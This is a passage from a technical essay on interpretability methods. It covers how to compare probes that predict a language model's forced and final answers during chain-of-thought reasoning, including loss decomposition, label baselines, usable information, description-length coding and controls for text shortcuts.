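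The other case comes from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves and then tried to read the board from its activations, with each square labelled black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while the best small neural networks got under 2% wrong. The network seemed to represent the board in a form that linear probes could not read.

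Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then got about 99% right in the later layers. The network predicts moves for both players, and with these labels the rule for a legal move is the same for both. The old labels failed because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If m is +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and s is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, the colour is the product m × s. A linear probe can add m and s but can't multiply them, and if each player is to move half the time, m by itself carries almost no information about colour.

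An answer probe could fail for the same reason. A model might represent an option as "the one I just calculated" or "the one still standing", which labels of A, B and C would not capture. But the Othello researchers knew the position after every move and could check their labels against it. The two sets of labels also describe the same board, since "mine" and "yours" can be converted into black and white if you know whose turn it is. The jump in accuracy therefore shows which description fits the network better.

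In a chain of thought, the closest equivalent to a known state is a set of intermediate values that follow from the problem itself, like the variables in the equations that Kudo and colleagues used. There is no such record of the answer that a model currently favours. The final answer and the forced answer result from different events rather than describing one known state, and one may be easier to predict than the other for reasons unrelated to belief.

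## Comparing the losses of probes with different targets

A probe can have a lower test loss on forced answers than on final answers for reasons that have nothing to do with what the model believes. Splitting the loss into parts shows what those reasons could be. Let T be the label and h the activation. Let p(T|h) be the true probability of each label given the activation, which nobody knows, and let q(T|h) be the probability that the probe assigns. The expected test loss is the average of −ln q(T|h), which equals

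E[−ln p(T|h)] + E[ln(p(T|h) / q(T|h))]

The average of −ln p(T|h) is the conditional entropy H(T|h), the uncertainty that remains about the label after making perfect use of the activation. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative. The mutual information I(T;h) is the amount by which the activation reduces the uncertainty, H(T) − H(T|h). Putting these together gives

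expected test loss = H(T) − I(T;h) + KL(p‖q)

In words, the loss is the label entropy, minus the information the activations carry about the label, plus the probe's excess loss.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, derive the same formula for probes that predict grammatical categories. They use it to show that a low loss can result from the activations containing a lot of information or from the probe fitting the task unusually well. They treat the label entropy, H(T), as a constant, which is fine when every probe predicts the same labels, but it can differ between probes that predict different labels.

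In the invented example below, a probe for forced answers beats a probe for final answers by 0.20 nats in three different ways.

| Probe | Label entropy | Information | Excess loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Forced answers, with more uneven labels | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Forced answers, with more information in the activations | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
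| Forced answers, with a better-fitted probe | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The test losses alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. Only the case where the activations contain more information supports the idea that they hold a midway answer.

### Uneven labels

A predictor that sees no activations does best by always outputting the label frequencies. Its expected loss, the baseline loss, is the label entropy H(T).

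The smallest model in the 2025 arithmetic experiment shows how much this can matter. For its immediate answers (74% C and 26% B), the baseline loss is

−0.74 ln 0.74 − 0.26 ln 0.26 = 0.573 nats

For its answers after a chain of thought (6% A, 39% B and 55% C), it is

−0.06 ln 0.06 − 0.39 ln 0.39 − 0.55 ln 0.55 = 0.865 nats

The loss is 0.292 nats lower for the immediate answers, although neither predictor has read anything from the model. These losses are illustrative. They were calculated from the letter frequencies rather than measured in the experiment, and forced answers from later in the chain probably had different frequencies. But they show that a letter preference alone can produce a sizeable gap. A uniform guess over three options has a loss of 1.099 nats, so a probe with a loss of 0.573 might seem to have removed almost half the uncertainty when it had only learned to favour C.

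Subtracting the baselines can reverse a ranking. Suppose the probe for immediate answers had a test loss of 0.55 nats and the probe for final answers had a test loss of 0.75. The probe for immediate answers has the lower loss by 0.20 nats, but it improves on its baseline by only 0.573 − 0.55 = 0.023 nats. The probe for final answers improves on its baseline by 0.865 − 0.75 = 0.115 nats, five times as much.

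It would be a mistake to conclude that the activations carry five times as much information about the final answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a gain of this kind is only a lower bound:

I(T;h) ≥ H(T) − test loss

This follows from the decomposition, because excess loss can only make the gain smaller than the information. The information also can't exceed the label entropy. In the example, the activations therefore carry between 0.023 and 0.573 nats about the immediate answer and between 0.115 and 0.865 nats about the final answer. These ranges overlap, so the activations could carry more information about either one. Accounting for the baselines removes the apparent evidence that they carry more about the immediate answer, but it doesn't prove that they carry more about the final answer.

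Another choice is whether to measure gains in nats or as shares of the label entropy. Pimentel and colleagues' results for English show that this can matter. They trained probes on activations from multilingual BERT, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to another word. They measured in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats).

| Target | Label entropy (bits) | Test loss (bits) | Gain (bits) | Gain as a share of label entropy |
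|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 3.38 | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 4.48 | 0.45 | 4.03 | 90% |

Part of speech has the lower test loss and the higher share, but grammatical relation has the larger gain in bits. Against a stricter baseline, a probe given only word embeddings without context, the gains were 0.16 bits for part of speech and 0.55 bits for grammatical relation. The gain in bits or nats is the better estimate of how much the activations reveal about the label, while the share is more useful for judging whether a probe is close to recovering the label completely.

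The baseline's frequencies should come from the training questions and its loss from the test questions, as with the probe. If a letter never occurs in training, as with A in the smallest model's immediate answers, a single A in the test set makes the baseline loss infinite. Adding one to every count avoids this. With 100 training labels, the baseline then gives A a probability of 1/103 and has a loss of 4.6 nats on each test question labeled A.

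### Labels that depend on position

In the 2025 experiment, a model's favourite letter sometimes depended on how many sentences it had written before the interruption. A single set of label frequencies for the whole chain hides this. Suppose that in the first half of every chain the forced answer is C on 80% of questions and A and B on 10% each, and that in the second half it is A on 80% and B and C on 10% each. Over the whole chain, A and C each have a frequency of 45% and B has 10%. The overall baseline is

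−2 × 0.45 ln 0.45 − 0.10 ln 0.10 = 0.949 nats

A predictor that uses separate frequencies for each half has a loss of

−0.80 ln 0.80 − 2 × 0.10 ln 0.10 = 0.639 nats

A probe can therefore gain 0.310 nats over the overall baseline by decoding the sentence index alone. The decomposition correctly counts this gain as information, because the sentence index helps predict the label. But the gain is unrelated to which answer the model favours on a particular question. A per-position baseline removes this gain.

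Knowing the position hardly helps predict final answers, because each question has the same final answer at every position. If all chains have the same number of sentences, the label frequencies are the same at every position, so the per-position baseline equals the overall one. If long chains end at C more often than short ones, a late position is slight evidence for C. An overall baseline is therefore roughly adequate for final-answer probes, but it can make forced-answer probes look better than they should.

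Per-position frequencies are noisier because each is estimated from fewer questions. Estimating the frequencies of K labels from N examples adds roughly (K − 1)/(2N) nats to the expected loss. For three options, this is 0.01 nats with 100 questions and 0.1 with ten. The added loss matters near the end of the longest chains, where few questions are left, and grouping several positions is a reasonable fix.

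Simply subtracting the per-position baseline can also underrate a probe. Suppose a probe can read something about the question but can't read the sentence index from the activation. The baseline has the index and the probe doesn't, so the gain may come out negative even though the activation contains something useful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline information to both probes. One receives the baseline input B together with the activation, and the other receives B together with a vector of zeros:

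gain beyond B = loss(B, 0) − loss(B, h)

For forced answers, B could be a code for the sentence index. We then credit the activation only for what it adds to the index, and we don't penalize the probe if the activation doesn't contain the index.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. They used the embeddings as B and part of speech as the target. Ordinary subtraction gave gains of 0.20 bits at the lower layer and 0.16 at the upper one, while the conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers came from the upper layer losing information that the embeddings already provided.

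### Answers that change later

Forced answers would have a real advantage if the model had an early answer that it later revised. Suppose the model leans equally often towards A, B and C at some point. The forced answer always matches this leaning, while the final answer matches it 80% of the time and is each of the other two options 10% of the time. A probe that reads the leaning perfectly has a loss of zero on forced answers. Its loss on final answers is at least 0.639 nats if the activation carries no other information about the final answer.

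Both targets have a label entropy of 1.099 nats here, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the information term. The activation carries 1.099 nats of information about the current leaning and 0.460 nats about the final answer. This pattern would justify using forced answers as a target.

The possible size of the gap depends on how often the model revises its answer. If it keeps its current answer 95% of the time and switches to each of the others 2.5% of the time, the lowest possible loss for final answers is 0.233 nats. That is less than the 0.292-nat difference between the smallest model's two baselines. The effect of an uncorrected letter preference could therefore be larger than the whole effect of occasional revisions.

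One might expect activations to be more informative about the current answer than about the final one in every case. The argument for this is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing can lose information but can't create it. Let L be the current leaning and F the final answer. If F depends on the activation only through L, then

I(h;F) ≤ I(h;L)

But that condition can easily fail in a transformer. Each new token can draw on the activations of all earlier tokens through attention, so an early activation can affect the final answer without acting through any current leaning. Suppose a model has just written 6,000 and still has to divide by 50. If interrupted, it answers C because it is biased toward that letter. If it continues, it calculates 120 and chooses B. The activation at "6,000" may help predict B, even though the forced answer C played no part in producing B. In an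 extreme case, the interrupted model always answers C. The forced answer then has zero entropy, so a probe for it has zero loss even though the activations carry no information about it. The activations may still carry some information about the final answer.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* suggests that something like this is normal on hard questions, because the model uses the text as a scratchpad and computes most of its answer very late, by attending over everything it has written. If that's right, a probe could gain more on final answers than on forced answers, and the forced answer would be a poor summary of what the early activations contribute.

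### Excess loss

Researchers can't measure excess loss directly, because they would need the true probabilities p(T|h). Overconfidence is a common source of excess loss. In the example from the first section, two probes each rank the right label first 80% of the time, but their losses are 0.639 and 1.068 nats. If the activations justify probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first probe has no excess loss and the second, which is overconfident, has 0.429 nats. Rescaling a probe's scores, using a scale fitted on a separate set of questions, often removes much of this error. Researchers should rescale the scores for both targets or for neither.

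Excess loss can also reverse the order of two probes' losses when the true order is known. An activation in BERT depends on both the word it belongs to and the context. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the word can in principle be recovered from the activation, so the activation carries at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone. But in Turkish, their probe on BERT activations had a loss of 0.36 bits, while their probe on context-free word embeddings had a loss of 0.23 bits. They attribute such results to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data. If excess loss can reverse a known order when both probes have the same target, a small gap between the losses for two different targets deserves considerable suspicion.

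*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines information as the loss without the activation minus the loss with it, after training on N examples, so the result depends on N. The difference can be negative, because a probe with many inputs and few examples fits accidental patterns. With very little data, predictions from BERT activations were worse than predictions from label frequencies alone. So when an answer probe does worse than its baseline, the activations may still be informative, and it's worth checking whether the loss falls with more training questions.

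A probe for one target may have a higher test loss because its training failed. Han and colleagues trained attention probes on activations from Qwen3-8B in a synthetic reasoning task, some to predict the final answer and others to predict the next mention, the option the model is about to name. The final-answer probes ended with training losses between 1.00 and 1.64 nats. The next-mention probes ended between 1.80 and 1.91, while a uniform guess would have scored about 1.79. A probe guesses uniformly if its output weights are all zero, so the next-mention probes had learned nothing useful even about their own training data. The test losses alone might have looked like a large difference between the two targets. Han and colleagues discarded the comparison and did not take it as evidence that the activations lacked the next mention.

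There are usually far fewer independent examples than activations. The belief-states post took 50,000 activations from its 500 questions, but counts them as only 500 independent samples and used strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) to limit overfitting.

A probe trained on final answers can fit the training data just by recognising the questions. Forced answers may change from sentence to sentence, so recognising the question is not enough to fit them, and training is more likely to produce a probe that generalises. The final-answer probe could therefore have more excess loss even if the activations carry as much information about final answers as about forced answers. However, forced answers from the same question are not fully independent labels, since they all depend on the same sum and options.

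A label that stays constant within a question is also easier to predict, because the probe needs only one good guess per question. Han and colleagues found this in another experiment with Qwen3-8B, on 467 exam questions, where both kinds of probe trained properly. At the earlier of two layers, the final-answer probes beat their baseline accuracy by 63 percentage points, and the next-mention probes beat theirs by 23. But the next mention varied within a question, with an average entropy of 1.18 bits (0.82 nats). A predictor that gave one letter per question could therefore reach 100% accuracy on the final answer but at most 58% on the next mention, even if it always chose the best letter. For this reason, Han and colleagues warn against interpreting the gap between the two kinds of probe as a difference in stored information.

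They also divided each gain by the largest gain possible over its baseline, and the final answer still scored higher, at 0.87 against 0.32. This corrects for different baselines but not for how the labels vary within a question. They compared accuracy rather than loss because they had not saved the numbers needed to calculate cross-entropy.

### Information that a given probe can use

Mutual information has a serious drawback as a measure of what a model has computed. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, if every sentence produces a distinct set of activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so the model's processing adds no information.

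When a model writes a chain of thought at temperature zero, the text so far determines both the final answer and the letter the model would rate highest if interrupted. If each partial text has its own distinct activation, that activation in principle determines both labels too. The information it carries about each label then equals that label's entropy, so the best possible loss is zero for both targets and all of the test loss is excess. This is true even when the model hasn't begun the calculation, because a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the question from the activation and run the model itself. The floor of 0.639 nats in the earlier example therefore assumes either that the model samples its later tokens at random or that the probe can't do this much computation.

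Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with this by fixing what the reader is allowed to compute. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information as

I_V(h→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|h)

Here H_V(T|h) is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach with the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any can reach without the activation. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because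 the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

Linear probes with a softmax can output any fixed set of label frequencies as closely as we like, so H_V(T) is simply the label entropy. The decomposition becomes

expected test loss = H(T) − I_V(h→T) + training shortfall

where the shortfall is the difference between the trained probe's loss and the best loss in its family. Information that no linear probe can read no longer counts as a failure of training. Instead, it drops out of the quantity being measured. This gives a more sensible question: how much can a linear probe learn about each target from these activations?

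The result still depends on the choice of probe family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information in a highly nonlinear form, with little of it usable. For example, linear probes could not read the Othello network's encoding of disc colour well. A model could also store its current leaning linearly and the information that will decide its final answer nonlinearly, or the reverse. A comparison using linear probes would then favour the linearly stored target because of its format.

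Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe regardless of its complexity, since it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and want researchers to choose it for reasons outside the theory. The second approach seems better to me for claims about belief, because a probe powerful enough to finish the arithmetic itself would make it hard to tell what the model has worked out from what the probe has. Trying a larger family is still a useful check. If V contains only linear probes and U contains those and others, at least as much information is usable by probes in U as by probes in V. So if a more flexible probe has a higher test loss, the cause is training or limited data. If changing the family reverses which target has the lower loss, the original gap probably reflects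 the format of the information more than its content.

### Counting the effort of learning

Usable information describes the best probe in a family, however hard that probe is to find. Description-length probing also counts the effort of finding it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in the shortest possible message. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs. But Bob doesn't have her probe, so the message also needs extra bits to make up for that.

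One way to do this is an online code. Alice sends a first block of labels at the cost of a uniform guess. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

t₁ ln K + the sum of the losses on each later block, before training on it

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of options. Suppose there are 400 questions with three options, one label each, in blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block costs 109.9 nats. If a probe for final answers then has an average loss of 1.00 on the second block and 0.80 on the third, the total is 109.9 + 100 + 160 = 369.9 nats. If a probe for forced answers has losses of 0.85 and 0.80, the total is 354.9. Both reach the same loss in the end, but the forced answers take less data to learn.

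The other method is a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, using less precision for the less important ones. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results. In one test on ELMo's word embeddings, a probe predicted tags assigned to words at random more accurately (96.3%) than real part-of-speech tags (93.7%). The variational code needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and only 163 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise the random tags word by word. Code lengths also varied little between random seeds, whereas the seed affected which of two ELMo layers gave the higher accuracy.

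Description length doesn't remove the problem of label entropy. Voita and Titov report compression relative to a uniform code, which works for comparing layers or models on one set of labels. With the smallest Qwen model's letter frequencies, a code that ignored the activations would compress the immediate answers by a factor of 1.92 and the final answers by 1.27. Compression for two different targets should therefore be measured relative to a code based on label frequencies, calculated separately for each position where necessary. The blocks should also consist of whole questions, because if they split a chain, Bob can guess the next final answer by recognising a question he has already seen.

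The method remains in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes in its account of a description-length probe. But the method's results depend on the size of the dataset. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot the loss against the size of the training set and show that description length corresponds to an area under this curve up to a chosen size. They propose fixing a target loss instead and measuring how much data or description length it takes to reach it. For probes with different targets, equal losses would again mean different things, so it would make more sense to fix an equal gain over the baseline. The full curve is more informative than any single summary, especially if the curves for the two targets cross.

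### Soft labels and uncertainty

A forced answer can also serve as a soft label, which keeps the probability of every letter. Even a perfect probe then has a loss equal to the label's entropy. For probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, this is 1.081 nats, whereas a perfect probe for the single letter A would have a loss of zero, so the two losses can't be compared directly.

Subtracting each soft label's entropy from the loss brings a perfect probe's loss to zero. The same entropy must be subtracted from the baseline's loss. Suppose half the labels are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and half are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Before the subtraction, the baseline's loss is 0.949 nats and a perfect probe's is 0.639. Afterward, they are 0.310 and zero. The probe improves on the baseline by 0.310 nats either way, but the zero loss makes it clear that the probe has recovered everything it could.

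Labels from resampling also need correcting for sampling noise. With K options and S independent continuations, even a probe that output the true distribution would have an average divergence of about (K − 1)/(2S) from the estimated one. For three options, that is 0.01 nats with a hundred continuations and 0.1 with ten, which could make a perfect probe look noticeably imperfect.

Both probes also need to be tested on the same activations. Final answers provide a label at every token, while forced answers exist only where someone interrupted the model, typically at the ends of sentences. If one test set contains more tokens from the end of the chain, where the answer is already in the text, its loss will be lower for that reason alone. Averaging the loss within each question before averaging across questions gives each question equal weight, however long its chain is.

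The uncertainty should also be calculated across questions. A question-level bootstrap draws whole questions at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. It then recalculates the difference between the two gains, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences gives the 95% confidence interval. Each draw should keep both targets' results for a question together, because a question that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other.

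Treating tokens as independent can make the interval far too narrow. Suppose the difference in gain has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats across 500 questions and barely varies within a question. The standard error is 0.8/√500 = 0.036 nats. Counting 100 tokens per question separately would give 0.0036 nats instead. A difference of 0.02 nats would then look highly significant, even though it is less than one standard error from zero.

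Han and colleagues used a paired bootstrap over questions in their exam experiment. The next-mention gain minus the final-answer gain was −0.398 in accuracy, with an interval from −0.459 to −0.336. This bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed or the choice of training questions. Han and colleagues also trained each probe with three seeds, and the differences for individual seeds lay between −0.419 and −0.382 across the two layers. Subsampling to balance the letters is another random choice, so researchers should repeat it too.

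A published comparison of two targets should include at least the following:

| What to report | How to obtain it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss for each target, in nats | Use the same questions, tokens and layer for both | Different positions can differ in difficulty |
| Overall baseline loss | Take label frequencies from training questions and score them on test questions | Uneven labels lower the loss without any activations |
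| Per-position baseline loss | Do the same for each sentence or group of sentences | A probe may be decoding only the sentence index |
| Gain over each baseline | Give it in nats and as a share of the baseline | The raw losses can rank the targets the wrong way round |
| Entropy of soft labels | Subtract its average from both the test loss and the baseline | A perfect probe otherwise has a loss above zero |
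| Probe family and training loss | Use the same families, tuning and recalibration for both targets | A probe may miss nonlinear information or fail to train |
| Test loss at several training sizes | Add whole questions at a time, and optionally give the description length | One target may simply need more data |
| Number of questions, and how often labels change within them | Count questions separately from tokens | Repeated labels are not independent examples |
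| Interval for the difference in gains | Resample whole questions in pairs, and repeat training with several seeds | A small gap may be noise |

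## Ruling out shortcuts in the labels and the text

A probe that beats the per-position baseline uses information about the individual question, but it may still be using a shortcut. The chain of thought may already have stated the answer, the model may be about to name an option that it will later reject, or the question may be so easy that nearly every chain ends at the same option. Each of these can lower an answer probe's test loss before the model has settled on an answer.

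### Answers already in the text

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to predict whether answers from Ouro-RLTT would be right before the model gave them. Ouro-RLTT has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin prompted it to solve small logic puzzles and finish with a line beginning "FINAL ANSWER", then cut each reasoning chain at that line and trained a linear probe on the activations before it. A later audit found that 871 of 1,557 chains (56%) had stated the correct conclusion before the cut, in sentences like "Therefore, the statement 'the valve is closed' is True." On those chains, the probe may have only detected the stated conclusion.

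On school arithmetic problems, Kirin had tried to prevent this by cutting the text earlier if the correct number appeared in it. This made the cut depend on the label. Chains that reached the correct number stopped there, while the others ran on to the answer line, so the stopping point helped reveal which chains were right.

Kirin then set the cut at 48 tokens without looking at the labels, and used a pattern-matching program to drop any chain that had already stated an answer. On the remaining chains, the probe had a ranking score of 0.758, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities the model gave its own tokens scored only 0.515. The program missed one answer format in 15 of the 412 test chains, but leaving these chains out hardly changed the difference between the two scores.

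The probe could still have been using words that tend to appear with right or wrong answers. The usual check is to train a classifier on the text alone. One version that needs little compute uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. It scored 0.641, well below the probe. But a fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa-v3-large, scored 0.770 on the same prompts and tokens, about level with the probe.

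A tie like this gives us no reason to think that the probe uses more than the words in the text. The model may still represent the information internally, since a strong enough text classifier could in principle match any probe.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows the same problem in a simpler setting. Probes on Qwen3-8B predicted the current state of a file's lock as the model worked through a series of commands. Their average accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for TF-IDF. Probe accuracy was highest (0.92 to 0.96) just after a lock value appeared in the text, and fell to between 0.55 and 0.70 five turns later. The accuracy of a rule that repeated the last value written for the file followed the same pattern, which suggests that the probes relied mostly on recent text.

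Poor labels can make a shortcut harder to notice. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether a model's written conclusions were correct. With labels based on matching keywords, the probes scored about the same (0.856) as a baseline of ten surface features, such as length and format (0.870). When two language models judged correctness instead, the probes scored 0.818 and the baseline scored 0.947. The model's failures were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot without activations.

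Text baselines don't always match probes, though. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, on three models, probes identified the type of reasoning step in a passage better overall than word-count classifiers did. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes did only modestly better than TF-IDF before the model started reasoning but much better afterwards. We would expect this if the reasoning added information that simple word counts miss.

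The choice of text reader can change the conclusion. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes and TF-IDF with monitors based on GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, on nine tasks. In one task, the methods had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Probes trained on other kinds of questions all had ranking scores above 0.90, while the GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance. This gap doesn't by itself show that the activations contain something the text doesn't, because TF-IDF, which uses only the text, also did much better than GPT-5.2. The monitors failed mostly because they predicted that the model was about to stop in at least 93% of cases, when the true rate was 50%.

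They also tried to remove shortcuts from the test data. They balanced the two labels for each question and within each 500-token range of length, since longer chains are more likely to be near their end. In another task, on whether a user's stated opinion had swayed a model, they found a shortcut they had not removed. A baseline that used only the uncertainty of the model's forced answers had a ranking score of 0.83, competitive with the best methods.

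In one of their tasks, which is close to predicting forced answers, the methods had to estimate the entropy of Qwen3-32B's forced answer at the end of each sentence. On new questions of the same kind, attention probes explained 42% of the variance, compared with 25% for the better GPT-5.2 monitor and 15% for TF-IDF. So the probes seem to have found something that these text-based methods missed, although the test set had only ten questions. On four other datasets, every method typically did worse than always predicting the average. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the methods had learned the wrong scale, because average entropy ranged from about 0.03 nats on one dataset to 0.45 on another.

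### The option about to be named

Chains of thought often discuss several options before choosing one. Just before the model writes an option's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, and an answer probe can pick this up. Han and colleagues separated the two signals by fitting the same kind of probe twice at the same tokens, once to predict the next option mentioned and once to predict the final answer.

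Their main task, DecisionDepth, uses synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature marks the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept the correct reasoning chains and took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the model had not yet named the right one. This left 353 positions. At each position, the next candidate the model mentions is wrong and its final answer is right, so no single prediction can match both.

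The probe gives each candidate k a score

s_k = (Ux)ᵀ(Va_k)

where x is the activation after some rescaling and a_k is a vector for the candidate, taken from the same layer of the model. The matrices U and V each reduce 2,560 numbers to four, so the probe has only 20,480 parameters. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score.

| Model and task | Positions | Next mention (null) | Final answer (null) | Gap |
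|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The null is the accuracy a probe could reach without reading the target. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to exclude the right one would guess it 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates the nulls would be 0.20 and 0.25. The gap compares the two accuracies after subtracting the average null for each:

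gap = [accuracy(next mention) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(final answer) − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, this difference is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.648 to 0.744. The probe could almost perfectly decode which option was about to be named, but it could barely decode the final answer.

Probes could read the next mention from layer 20 of 32 onwards, not only at the last layer, where the model has to predict its next token. The final answer stayed close to its null at every layer tested. The evidence is weaker on the logical deduction puzzles. Only 61 positions there came before any mention of the right answer, so the figures in the table also include later positions.

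Han and colleagues also measured accuracy on the final answer in the tokens before the model first writes it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before that point, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. This rise, like the peak that Sosis found at the words "The answer is", mainly shows that the model is about to write the answer.

The low score for the final answer leaves open whether the earlier positions contain a weak signal. Han and colleagues counted an answer as readable only if its accuracy was at least three standard errors above the null. With 353 positions, the standard error is √(0.186 × 0.814 / 353) = 0.021, so a probe with an accuracy below about 0.248 would not have passed. On a broader set of 883 positions, some of them after the model had named the right candidate, accuracy was 0.232 against a null of 0.187, which passed, although the excess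 over the null was only slightly larger than on the smaller set.

The researchers tested how weak a signal the probe could detect by adding the right candidate's vector to each activation and refitting the probe, then repeating this with smaller doses of the vector. Qwen3.5-4B's final-answer accuracy was 0.975 at full dose, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 with nothing added. So the procedure would have detected an answer stored in this form at a tenth of the full dose. However, the model could store its answer in another direction, and the test doesn't measure how well the probe would find it there. On the logical deduction puzzles, the probe failed to detect even the one-tenth dose, so the low final-answer score there is much less informative.

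A larger probe might have found what the small one missed. Han and colleagues tested this at a different point, before the model had written any reasoning. They trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, to predict the final answer without regularisation. Training accuracy rose with size from 0.300 to 0.959, but held-out accuracy stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the null of 0.176, because the larger probes had memorised the training puzzles. This is good evidence against a readily accessible answer at the start of the chain, but they did not run the same test at the positions just before a mention.

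### A case where the final answer was easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with Qwen3-8B on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam benchmark. The model reasoned at length before answering, and an attention probe read the activations from the whole chain of thought up to each position. The researchers tested every position where the model would, within 64 tokens, name an option other than its final answer. Both the upcoming option and the final answer could be decoded, but the final-answer probe improved far more over its baseline, as the previous section described.

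A probe that read only the next mention would have failed here, because the next mention was never the final answer. The researchers chose some further checks after seeing the main result, and these make other simple explanations less likely. At positions before the model had referred to any option letter, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter beat the baseline by only 17.5 points over all positions. On 242 questions with positions both before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy rose from 0.731 before the mention to 0.900 after it. The mention helped the probe, but the probe could often predict the answer earlier.

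The 102 questions that the model answered incorrectly are the most informative. On these, the probe chose the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. If the probe had been solving the questions, or reading which option the model represented as true, it should have favoured the correct answer. Instead, it seems to have predicted the answer this model's reasoning would reach. This comparison was impossible in the DecisionDepth experiment because all the chains ended at the correct answer.

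Even so, the text could explain part of the result. A chain can contain an argument for the content of an option ("it must be the mitochondria") long before the option's letter appears, and a search for letters would miss this. The question's wording can also suggest a particular wrong answer. Training a text-only classifier on the same questions and chains would show how much these cues contribute.

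We can't yet say why the two experiments disagree, because they used different models, tasks, probes and prompts, tested different positions, and defined the next mention differently. Han and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the same procedure, but neither model produced usable results on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory run on the exam questions with Qwen3.5-4B, the gain at the earlier of two layers was 35.6 points lower for the next mention than for the final answer, the same order as in Qwen3-8B. At the later layer, the average included a probe that had failed to train properly.

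Qwen3.5-4B has shown both patterns, so a difference between models probably isn't the whole explanation. Differences between the tasks may matter more. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on DecisionDepth when it had to answer immediately, so it probably had no early answer for a probe to find, whereas many exam questions mostly require recall. This is a guess that the failed comparison could have tested.

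If a probe can't fit its training data, its test loss is not evidence that information is absent. In a diagnostic run for Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, only 2 of 12 next-mention attention probes reduced their training loss, but the small probe had predicted the next mention on the same task and model with an accuracy of 0.966. The comparison is not exact, because the positions and the model's reasoning mode were different, but it seems unlikely that the model was writing names without any information about them.

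### Easy and hard questions

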